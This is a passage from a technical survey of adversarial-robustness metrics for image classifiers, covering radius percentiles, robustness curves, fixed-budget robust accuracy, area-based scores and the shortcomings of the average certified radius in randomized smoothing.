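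A low percentile can also support a statement about new images. A sample of 10,000 contains an average of 100 images from the most vulnerable 1% of the population, and at least 84 about 95% of the time. We can therefore be 95% confident that at most 1% of the population has a radius below the 84th smallest in the sample. This allows more exceptions than the 0.03% for the minimum, but the 84th smallest radius is larger and varies much less from sample to sample.

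Misclassified images can still make a low percentile zero. The LeNet that Bastani and colleagues tested got 92 of 10,000 digits wrong. If each error counts as a radius of zero, the first percentile, which is the 100th smallest radius, is the eighth smallest among the correctly classified digits. Their CIFAR-10 network got 8.7% of images wrong, so its first percentile would be zero. An evaluator can choose a percentile above the error rate, or compute it over only the correctly classified images and report accuracy next to it.

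### The largest radius

The largest radius is the budget at which robust accuracy reaches zero, because by then even the most robust image has failed. It is 0.8 for model A and 2.5 for model B, even though most of B's images are easier to attack than A's. The largest radius describes only one image. Adding images to the set can raise it but never lower it, and in the log-normal example it doubles between 100 and 10,000 images.

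The largest radius has a natural upper limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that every input has adversarial examples beyond some perturbation size. This assumes that the network gives more than one answer. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no ℓ∞ radius can be above 1, since a perturbation of that size can turn any image into any other.

A very large measured radius may only mean that the attack failed to find a smaller perturbation. If an attack badly overestimates the radius for one image in 1,000, a set of 10,000 will contain about ten such images, and the largest measured radius will probably come from one of them. The smallest radius is less affected, because overestimates matter only if they occur on the most vulnerable images.

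We can use the upper end of the range to check an attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, which is correct for only one class. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at 0.5 is therefore at most 10%, and a higher measured accuracy means the attack missed some perturbations.

The largest radius also helps set the range of a search, a plot or an integral. Bosman and colleagues ended their MNIST grid at 0.4 so that every image would fail somewhere within it. Stopping a robustness curve too early can reverse a comparison. The area under the curve up to 2.5 is 0.56 for A and 0.72 for B, but stopping at 0.8 leaves A at 0.56 and lowers B to 0.36.

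### Which figure suits which purpose

The median radius shows how a model behaves on a typical image, which neither extreme does. The extremes are more useful for finding unusual images, and the images then matter more than their radii. An image with a tiny radius may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Giraudon and colleagues show that the CIFAR-10 images with the highest loss are hard for people too.

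Unusually large radii can also be suspicious. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* considers an attacker who knows that the system rejects inputs with small radii and therefore creates adversarial examples with large ones. To see whether such inputs might stand out, the paper examines the estimated radii of ordinary inputs. Their distribution was consistent with a bell curve for 25 networks but not for nine others, so a test based on that curve would not suit every network.

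The smallest certified radius gives a guarantee that holds for every image in a fixed list. No useful classifier can offer such a guarantee for every possible input because, as Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri observed, only a constant classifier can meet it. Suppose every possible image had an ℓ∞ radius of at least 8/255. We could then change a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in 32 equal steps, each smaller than 8/255. No step could change the answer, so the classifier would give both pictures the same label. The same argument works for any two images and any positive radius.

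A useful guarantee must therefore leave out some of the images along such a path. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider only inputs drawn from the data distribution, and measure the share whose radius is at least r. In *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Ravi Mangal and colleagues call the usual definitions too strong for practical networks, and require only that a network be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over realistic inputs.

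Other researchers leave out inputs on which the network is unsure. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) fixes a type of perturbation and looks for the lowest confidence above which no input of a given class changes its label. According to Blohm and colleagues, exact methods of this kind work only on networks with hundreds of weights. A classifier can also decline to answer near its boundaries. A design by Leino and colleagues, described in the survey by Wang, Ai and colleagues, adds a "no answer" class that keeps any two inputs with different labels at least a fixed distance apart. An image changed gradually from a cat to a dog therefore passes through a stretch where the classifier gives no answer.

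## Robust accuracy and the whole robustness curve

The mean, the median and the extremes all turn a list of radii into a distance. Most published comparisons fix the distance instead and report a share of images. The robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with a radius above ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with radius > ε) / (number of images).

An image whose radius is exactly ε doesn't count towards ρ(ε), because the attacker may use a perturbation of that size. A misclassified image has a radius of zero and never counts, so ρ(0) is the ordinary accuracy. The robustness curve plots ρ(ε) for every budget ε.

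Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed the name "robustness curve" in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. They plotted robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, which rises with the perturbation budget. They also defined a "margin curve", which uses the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted label, so it starts at zero however many images the classifier gets wrong.

### The curves of models A and B

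The curves of models A and B, which rank in opposite orders by mean and median, both start at 90%. A's curve stays there up to a budget of 0.4, then falls in steps and reaches zero at 0.8. B's curve starts to fall at 0.1 and reaches 30% by 0.3. It stays at 30% until 1.5 and reaches zero only at 2.5.

At a budget of 0.45, robust accuracy is 80% for A and 30% for B. At 1.0, it is 0% for A and still 30% for B. The curves cross at 0.7, where A's accuracy drops from 40% to 20%.

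We can read every summary discussed so far from such a curve. The curve leaves out only which images fail at each perturbation size, so two models with the same curve may fail on quite different images.

The distances that an attack finds give a curve on or above the true one, and certified radii give a curve on or below it. The true curve cannot rise, because a perturbation that fits within one budget also fits within any larger one. If a measured curve rises, the attack has missed perturbations that change the classifier's answer. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio, 2021) reports some CIFAR-10 curves that rise again at large perturbations. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, which tries a single perturbation at each size and ignores smaller ones that already worked.

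### Why the area under the curve is the mean radius

Consider a single image with radius r. Its own "curve" is 1 for every budget below r and 0 from r onwards, so the area under it is r. The curve for n images is the average of n such steps. Writing [rᵢ > ε] for a quantity that is 1 if image i has a radius above ε and 0 otherwise, we get

∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (1/n) · Σ ∫₀^∞ [rᵢ > ε] dε = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ.

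The right-hand side is the mean radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. For A and B we can check this by adding up rectangles, each as wide as a flat stretch of the curve and as high as the robust accuracy there:

- A: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56
- B: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.72

If we stop the integral at some budget E, each image contributes its radius or E, whichever is smaller. The area up to E is therefore the capped mean, which we obtained earlier from adversarial frequency and severity.

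### Five training methods in three different orders

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one budget, five for several, and five for the whole range. Three of the last five were about randomized smoothing, which yields a radius for each image anyway.

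To show what a single budget can hide, Risse and colleagues compared five small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. One had standard training and one had adversarial training. The "robust loss" network was trained to be provably robust. The two "maximum margin" networks were trained with a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, in one case combined with adversarial training and in the other aimed at all norms at once. Converted from robust error to robust accuracy, the ℓ∞ results were:

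| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Maximum margin for all norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last among the four hardened networks at 8/255. Researchers at the time considered all three budgets reasonable for CIFAR-10. Some of the changes in ranking depend on a difference of one percentage point, but adversarial training goes from 5 points ahead of the robust loss to 11 behind and then 19 behind across the three budgets. The accuracies are of historical interest only, since current networks do far better at 8/255.

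Risse and colleagues also proved that crossings can occur between any budgets. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other.

In their construction, each image can be a single number. Suppose we want the first classifier to have higher robust accuracy at budgets 1 and 3, and the second at 2 and 4. Both label a number "positive" if it is above a boundary, which is −4 for the first and +4 for the second. The dataset has four negative images, two at −5.5 and two at −7.5, and three positive ones, one at 4.5 and two at 6.5. Both classifiers label all seven correctly.

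Within a budget of 4, an attacker can fool the first classifier only on negative images, because the nearest positive one is 8.5 away from its boundary. Likewise, the second classifier fails only on positive images. Moving the negative images therefore changes one curve within this range and leaves the other alone, so we can make the curves cross as often as we want:

| Budget | Images the first classifier still gets right | Images the second still gets right |
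|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

The theorem concerns data built for the purpose, so it doesn't tell us how often real curves cross.

### Signs of training for one budget

If everybody tests at the same budget, a training method can do well by moving the decision boundary just past that budget. In an extreme case, every image would have a radius of 0.101, so robust accuracy would be 100% at a budget of 0.1 and zero at 0.101.

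Risse and colleagues plotted one robustness curve per dataset for networks trained with the maximum-margin penalty and adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the slope changed close to 0.1, the ℓ∞ budget used in training. They describe this bend as a possible sign of overfitting to that budget, and report no such bend for road signs or CIFAR-10. The evidence is weak because it comes from one network per dataset. The bend may also be harmless, since the networks were trained to withstand changes only up to 0.1.

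The MNIST results of Schott and colleagues, discussed earlier, show a sharper drop. The Madry network still classified 88% of images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, but its median distance was only 0.34, so its accuracy fell to about 50% by a budget of 0.34. Binary ABS was less accurate at 0.3 but had a higher median distance, so the two curves cross between 0.3 and 0.34, which testing only at 0.3 would not reveal.

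### How much thirty networks change places

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a range of budgets on the 30 hardened networks from their attack experiments, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and ranked the networks at each budget. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks changed rank by at least five places within the range. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten changed by at least two places.

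Some of the swaps in these counts matter little. At very small budgets, the ranking is close to the ranking by ordinary accuracy. At very large budgets, only a few images are still classified correctly, so the ranking depends on those few. Differences can also be tiny at budgets in between. Under the largest attack ensemble, the three best ImageNet networks had robust accuracies of 54.1%, 54.0% and 53.1% at a budget of 4/255.

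Scionis and colleagues also looked for pairs of networks that swap ranks only at perturbations larger than the standard budget. In ℓ∞ they found only one such pair, on ImageNet. Much of the reordering on ImageNet probably happens below 4/255, where networks with high ordinary accuracy still have an advantage.

### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). It mirrors the index they use for grading attacks. They first construct an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network in the pool is on that image. The curve of this imaginary network is the "defense frontier". The index is then

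DOI = A / A\*,

where A is the area under a network's own curve and A\* is the area under the frontier. Both areas run from zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

No network in the pool has a larger measured radius on any image than the imaginary one. By the time the frontier reaches zero, every other curve must have reached it too. A is therefore the full area under the network's curve, which we have just seen is its mean radius:

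DOI = (mean radius of the network) / (mean of the best radius on each image).

The denominator is the same for every network in the pool, so the index ranks them exactly by mean radius, as measured by the attacks. Like the mean, it can be raised by a few large radii. Suppose the radii of A and B are listed in the same image order. The best radii then average 0.93, and the DOI is 60% for A and 77% for B, although B fails on seven of ten images at a budget of 0.3. If B's largest radius rose from 2.5 to 5.0, B's score would rise to 82% and A's would fall to 47%, even though A's radii had not changed.

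Adding a network to the pool can lower the other scores in the same way, but it can't change their order. Scionis and colleagues fix and publish a reference pool so that scores stay comparable. The order also hardly depends on how long the attacks run. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

Their ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10 contain real cases that resemble A and B. The table gives four of the 20 networks, using the largest ensemble for both measures:

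| Network | Norms used in training | Robust accuracy at 0.5 (rank) | DOI (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | ℓ2 | 73.4% (2nd) | 70.4% (4th) |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% (5th) | 59.5% (8th) |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% (14th) | 73.9% (3rd) |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% (15th) | 60.4% (7th) |

An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can make C9 wrong on 41% of images and C19 on 30%, but C9 has the slightly higher index. C8 moves up eleven places because its mean distance is 24% larger than C19's, and that advantage comes from budgets above 0.5.

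In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the choice makes little difference. If we rank the same 20 networks by robust accuracy at 8/255 and then by DOI, no network with a robust accuracy above zero moves by more than two places.

Scionis and colleagues warn that the area doesn't show whether a network is stronger at small or at large perturbations, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. The index doesn't require a chosen budget, but it gives every budget up to the largest radius in the pool the same weight, which is an odd choice for most attackers.

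### The case for a fixed budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses one budget per leaderboard. The budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Each leaderboard reports ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy, with the latter measured under AutoAttack or any outside attack that lowers it further.

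The most obvious benefit is that results from different years and teams can be compared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the leaderboards held 186 hardened models, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. The best of those 98 has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, compared with 66.56% for the top entry shown in the RobustBench paper, from March 2021. Mean or median radii could also be compared over time, but only if every team had used minimum-norm attacks of similar strength.

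A fixed budget also defines a threat that a reader can judge, such as an attacker who changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. Croce and colleagues take their budgets from the literature and explain that they are small enough to leave the true label unchanged. They also match the budgets to those used in training. They criticise an earlier benchmark partly for using excessively large perturbations and for testing models under threats they were never trained for.

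Risse and colleagues object that they found no published reasons for the usual budgets. The condition that a perturbation must not change the true label only sets an upper limit. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, judged perturbations of 16/255 barely detectable on CIFAR-10, while at 30/255 the class became hard to recognise. By this standard 8/255 is acceptable, but so are 4/255 and 12/255, and models may rank differently at each. Testing models at the budget used in training is fair to them, but it also gives developers a reason to tune models to that budget.

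Testing one budget takes little compute, particularly for weak models. AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. In the experiments of Scionis and colleagues, it needed an average of 192 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of zero, and 6,687 on one with 67.8%. These figures imply that an image needs nearly 10,000 queries if it survives all four attacks and about 200 if it fails at once. A minimum-norm attack has to keep looking for a smaller perturbation even after it succeeds. Verification also takes less compute at one budget, because a proof needs a single verifier query, while finding a radius requires a search.

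Finally, distances irrelevant to the threat don't affect robust accuracy. Raising B's largest radius from 2.5 to 5.0 doesn't change its robust accuracy at 0.45. The attack's errors also matter less, because overestimating an image's distance changes robust accuracy only if it moves the image from below the budget to above it.

The drawback is that an image with a radius of 7.9/255 counts the same as a misclassified one, and an image with a radius of 8.1/255 counts the same as one whose answer no perturbation can change. Ordinary accuracy gives a second point on the curve, at a budget of zero, and shows that the curves of hardened and unhardened classifiers can cross. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's list has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier without hardening. The unhardened classifier is therefore ahead at a budget of zero, but networks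 with standard training usually have a robust accuracy close to zero at 8/255.

### Areas with a limited range

Between a single budget and the full area lie measures that use only part of the curve. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, start from a formula that covers all of them:

R = ∫ ρ(ε) · p(ε) dε.

Here p(ε) describes how likely each perturbation budget is. Putting all the probability on 8/255 gives the robust accuracy at 8/255. Spreading it evenly from 0 to some limit M gives the area under the curve up to M, divided by M. Each image contributes the probability that the attacker's budget is smaller than that image's radius. Comparing A and B by their full areas therefore means assuming that budgets between 1.5 and 2.5 are as likely as budgets between 0 and 1.0.

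Bouniot and colleagues weight all perturbation sizes equally up to a limit, and call the result the area under the accuracy curve. They suggest a limit of 16/255, beyond which people begin to notice the perturbation, or 30/255, beyond which they may no longer recognise the object. A has the larger area for any limit between 0.1 and about 1.47, and B does for larger limits.

The area under the robustness curve needs some correction, because a classifier that ignores the image can score higher than a hardened one. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of a balanced ten-class set at every budget. In ℓ∞, where no budget above 1 makes sense, the area under its curve is 0.1, or 25.5/255. A hardened network whose curve fell in a straight line from 90% at zero budget to zero at 30/255 would have an area of 13.5/255.

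The accuracy-robustness area of Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, removes the constant classifier's advantage by counting only the area between a classifier's curve and that of a naive classifier. With ten equally common classes, the naive classifier's curve is a flat line at 10%, so the constant classifier scores zero. Woods and colleagues divide each perturbation's ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, that square root is about 55.4.

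If a curve falls roughly in a straight line, this area is half the height above the baseline times the perturbation size at which the curve meets it. Woods and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Size at which accuracy falls to 10% | Accuracy-robustness area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 90.9% | about 0.03 | 0.0124 |
| ResNet-44 trained by Woods and colleagues | 68.4% | about 0.07 | 0.0197 |

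The area under the second network's curve is 59% larger, although that network gets more than three times as many unaltered images wrong. The curves cross at about 0.013, or 0.72 in plain ℓ2, so the first network is more accurate at RobustBench's budget of 0.5. Woods and colleagues note that a perturbation of 0.013 is generally invisible. The second network is therefore more accurate against some changes that an attacker could plausibly hide, but an operator who mostly sees unaltered images would still be better off with the first.

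McCoppin and colleagues limit the range by accuracy, arguing that nobody will use a classifier once its accuracy falls below some viable level τ, so differences below τ are irrelevant. Their expected viable performance is the area under the curve up to the budget at which accuracy first drops below τ. They count the whole area down to zero accuracy, while Woods and colleagues subtract the baseline. McCoppin and colleagues recommend deriving τ from the application and, where that is impossible, suggest defaults based on the number of classes, such as 25% for ten classes.

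One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a ResNet-50 given standard training with three versions adversarially trained at different ℓ2 budgets. The standard network scored best for thresholds τ above about 95%, and the network trained at a budget of 0.25 scored best between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, networks trained against larger perturbations scored best.

Applied to A and B, with ten classes assumed, the measures give the following results:

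| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.45 | 80% | 30% |
| Robust accuracy at 1.0 | 0% | 30% |
| Full area (mean radius) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Area up to 0.8, divided by 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Area above a 10% baseline | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Expected viable performance, τ = 50% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Expected viable performance, τ = 25% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

B's expected viable performance changes abruptly with the accuracy threshold τ because its curve has a long flat stretch at 30% accuracy. That stretch counts in full if τ is 30% or less and not at all if τ is 31%. Using an accuracy threshold avoids having to choose a largest budget, but for a curve of this shape, the choice of threshold matters just as much.

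All these areas depend on ordinary accuracy as well as on distance. Cinà and colleagues conclude that areas cannot be compared fairly between models whose curves start at different heights. Kunhardt and colleagues therefore divide the area by the accuracy at the start of the chosen range and by the length of the range. They were comparing the robustness of networks that recognise digits with that of networks that recognise objects, and digits are easier to classify.

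When used to compare two models on the same images, this division has the same drawback as leaving misclassified images out of the mean. Over the range from 0 to 0.8, model C scores 0.88 and model A scores 0.78, even though C is A with three more errors.

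## The average certified radius and why it misleads

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of the certified radii that randomized smoothing gives the images in a test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Like any mean radius, it equals the area under a curve, in this case the curve of certified accuracy against the radius r. Certified accuracy at r is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

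### How the score became standard

In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced a training method that enlarges certified radii directly. They needed another way to compare it with earlier methods because certified accuracy depends on the radius r, which makes it hard to rank two models unless one is better at every r. In their CIFAR-10 results with a noise level σ of 0.25, MACER certified 59% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method, but at 0.75 it certified 43%, compared with 47% for the earlier method. By ACR, MACER ranked higher, with 0.556 to the earlier method's 0.538.

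Other researchers adopted the score. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the base network and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten used the ACR, and in seven of the eight, the proposed method did not have the highest certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues conclude that these seven claims rested on the ACR alone. That may be slightly too strong, since researchers can also base such a claim on particular radii at which their method leads, as Zhai and colleagues did.

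### A constant classifier can reach any score

A classifier that answers "cat" to everything gets the largest radius that smoothing can certify on every cat picture. This maximum is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) for N noisy copies and an error probability of α. With K equally common classes, the classifier's ACR is this maximum divided by K. The maximum grows without limit as N grows, so the ACR does too. Sun and colleagues prove this for any dataset.

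With ten classes, however, the constant classifier needs an impractical number of copies to get a high score. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies of each image, it would score 0.38, while an ordinary network trained on noisy images scores 0.534. The constant classifier would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies of each image to reach 0.844, the highest score in the paper at this noise level.

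With only two classes, the constant classifier is a serious competitor. Sun and colleagues compare it with a model that has p_A = 0.9 on every image, meaning that the base network gives the correct answer on 90% of noisy copies. The classes are balanced, σ is 1 and α is 0.001. With N = 100, the scores work out as follows:

- For the constant model, all 100 copies agree, so the lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/100) = 0.933. The radius is Φ⁻¹(0.933) = 1.50 on the half of the images it gets right and zero on the rest, which averages 0.750.
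- For the other model, about 90 copies agree, and the lower limit on p_A is about 0.775. The radius is Φ⁻¹(0.775), or about 0.756, on every image.

The first three rows of the table are their figures, and the last applies the same formulas to the usual number of copies.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant model | ACR, model with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
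| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The order changes twice between 50 and 200 copies, although neither model has changed. The gaps in these reversals are small, at most 0.021. The last row is more troubling because the second model can never score above Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, however many copies we use, while the constant model passes that value at about 1,330 copies. From then on, a model that is wrong on half of all images ranks above one that is right on all of them. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 would rank them sensibly, with 50% for the constant model and 100% for the other.

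### Why easy images count for so much

The radius formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gets steeper as p_A approaches 1. Its slope is 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 5.7σ at 0.9, 37σ at 0.99 and almost 300σ at 0.999. At the cap for 100,000 copies, the slope is about 3,600σ, more than a thousand times its value at 0.5.

A small improvement on an easy image can therefore add as much to the ACR as a large improvement on a hard one. With 100,000 noisy copies, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. An image whose p_A rises from 0 to 0.76 gains the same 0.7σ. The network corrects its answer on fewer than 1 in 100 noisy copies in the first case and on 76 in 100 in the second.

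Images with p_A below 0.5 add nothing to the average, so raising an image's p_A from 0.1 to 0.45 leaves the average unchanged. This is partly because the usual formula assumes that all remaining votes could go to a single other class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a version that also uses the runner-up's probability and can certify an image with p_A below 0.5. If the correct class has 40% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(0.4) − Φ⁻¹(0.2)), or about 0.29σ.

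Zhai and colleagues had already noticed the steep slope in 2020, because it made training unstable. Their solution was to stop rewarding increases in an image's radius during training once it reached 4σ, a limit they chose.

The slope is arguably not an error, because the easy image does gain 0.7σ of guaranteed distance and a mean radius is supposed to count distance. Sun and colleagues also say that their argument doesn't show that p_A is easier to raise on easy images. Experiments would be needed to show whether the score has led researchers to neglect hard images.

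### What newer training methods did to hard images

The simplest way to prepare a network for smoothing is Gaussian training, which adds random noise to the training images. Sun and colleagues compared it with five later methods on CIFAR-10. The later methods produced more images with p_A close to 1, but also more with p_A close to 0. At all three noise levels tested, each later method had a higher ACR than Gaussian training and a lower accuracy at radius zero.

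The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 1 for four of the six methods. Consistency training penalises a network for giving different answers on noisy copies of the same image, and CAT-RS trains differently on easy and hard images.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Consistency | 0.757 | 45.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 16.6% |
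| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |

Consistency training and MACER have almost the same ACR, yet MACER misclassifies six more of every hundred unperturbed images. This loss doesn't show in the ACR because MACER's small advantage at large radii offsets it in the average. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on ACR but never learns to recognise certain difficult faces.

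The size of the loss in accuracy depends on the baseline. In the original comparison at σ = 0.25, accuracy at radius zero was 81% for MACER and 75% for Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues measured 78.7% for MACER and 81.3% for Gaussian training. They trained their Gaussian baseline on four noisy copies of each image at a time, as newer methods do, which probably explains much of the baseline's improvement.

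The size of an image's gradient during training is a rough measure of how much that image influences the network. At σ = 0.5, easy images (p_A above 0.5) had gradients 0.45 times as large as hard ones under Gaussian training, and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS. The other three methods fell between 0.78 and 1.00. These ratios don't follow the ACR closely, since Consistency training has the lowest ratio of the three but the second-lowest ACR. The evidence that hard images lose influence is clear for CAT-RS, but the link to the ACR is looser for the other methods.

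### Raising the score on purpose

If the ACR mostly measures success on easy images, it should be possible to get a high score by training on them almost exclusively. Sun and colleagues tried this with three changes to Gaussian training:

1. Partway through training, they discarded every image with p_A below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level. This removed 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.
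2. They showed the network the remaining images more often the larger their certified radius was, and updated these weights every ten passes through the data.
3. When the network was right on a noisy copy, they used a few attack steps to turn the noise in a more harmful direction without changing its length. Random noise rarely fools the network on very easy images, so there is otherwise little left to learn from them.

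The recipe reached the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at every noise level:

| σ | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Recipe, main result | Recipe, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.759 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.843 |

The recipe's lead is substantial only at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, its average over three runs is slightly below the CAT-RS score. On ImageNet, where it was run without its second step to save time, the recipe did not rank first at any noise level, but it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best method's gain over Gaussian training. Coming this close to several years of published progress is still strong evidence that ACR can rise without better results on hard images.

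At σ = 0.25, discarding images by itself raised the ACR from 0.486 to 0.515, while accuracy at radius zero barely changed, falling from 81.3% to 81.2%. Certified accuracy improved at every larger radius tested. Adding only the adversarial noise raised the ACR more, to 0.537, but lowered accuracy at radius zero to 76.7%. But at σ = 1, discarding images reduced accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%.

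The recipe also makes networks more robust at large distances. At σ = 0.5, a network trained with it had 29.0% of test images certified at a radius of 1.5, compared with 9.4% for Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress of this kind.

### Which of these problems any mean would have

Large radii can offset small ones in a mean. At σ = 1, for example, the recipe and Gaussian training both certify 36.5% of images at a radius of 0.5. The recipe is 9.5 points less accurate at radius zero, but its average certified radius is 58% higher, and that entire lead comes from radii above 0.5.

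The constant classifier is also a problem for means in general, as the area under its robustness curve showed. Smoothing caps the certified radius at a value that depends on N, σ and α, which are the evaluator's choices as well as properties of the system under test. At σ = 0.25 and N = 100,000, the cap is about 0.95. The cap usefully limits how much a single image can contribute to the average.

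The ACR's dependence on σ is a particular problem because more noise can raise the ACR while making the classifier less useful. On ImageNet, Gaussian training scored 0.476 at σ = 0.25 and 0.875 at σ = 1, despite the loss of ordinary accuracy described earlier. But *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the ACR peaked somewhere between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 and then fell, as the noise erased the regions the classifier was meant to recognise.

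How much N matters for rankings is less certain. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, continue to use the ACR and derive a formula for how it shrinks with fewer copies. Compared with an unlimited number of copies, N copies give a fraction of about

1 − 1.64·z/√N,

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The fraction is 0.46 for 100 copies and 0.95 for 10,000. It contains nothing about the model, so if it held exactly, changing N would shrink every model's score in the same proportion and leave the ranking alone.

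But the formula assumes that almost all images have p_A above 0.7 and that none has p_A exactly 1. The constant classifier violates the second condition. Ordinary networks can violate the first, since Sun and colleagues found that 20% to 50% of CIFAR-10 images had p_A below 0.5 after training. Rankings of ordinary networks may be steadier than the two-class example suggests, but this is not guaranteed.

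Scores computed with different numbers of copies are not comparable. Seferis and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about images, and certified whether its replies to harmful requests stayed harmless when the image changed. When they used 100 copies instead of 10,000, the ACR fell by about half, while certified accuracy averaged over all radii fell by only about 15%.

### Reporting the distribution of p_A

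Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using the ACR and propose two replacements. One is the distribution of p_A, estimated with many copies, such as 100,000. Its plot shows, for each value p, the share of images whose p_A is at least p.

Its main advantage is that readers can work out the certified accuracy for any smaller number of copies without running the network again. Suppose somebody wants to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, but can run only 100 copies and accepts an error probability of 0.01. They find the smallest p_A that would normally certify this radius, 0.81, and look up the share of images with a higher p_A. For the recipe's network this share is 31.6%, compared with the 36.5% certified with 100,000 copies. The 31.6% is an expected value, since the noise differs from run to run.

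The conversion also works in reverse, so published curves based on many copies also give the distribution of p_A. At a fixed σ, the two plots therefore contain nearly the same information. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images with p_A above Φ(r/σ), apart from the small correction for estimating p_A. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 is barely visible on the p_A scale, but on the radius scale it is about as wide as the step from 0.5 to 0.78.

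The distribution doesn't remove the difficulty that led to the ACR, because one model counts as better only if it has the larger share at every p from 0.5 upwards. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS is better than SmoothMix, another recent method, in this sense. But none of the newer methods is better than Gaussian training, which has the largest share for p between 0.5 and about 0.65 at every noise level. Distributions at different noise levels also can't be compared directly, since a p_A of 0.9 means a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.

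### Reporting certified accuracy at several radii

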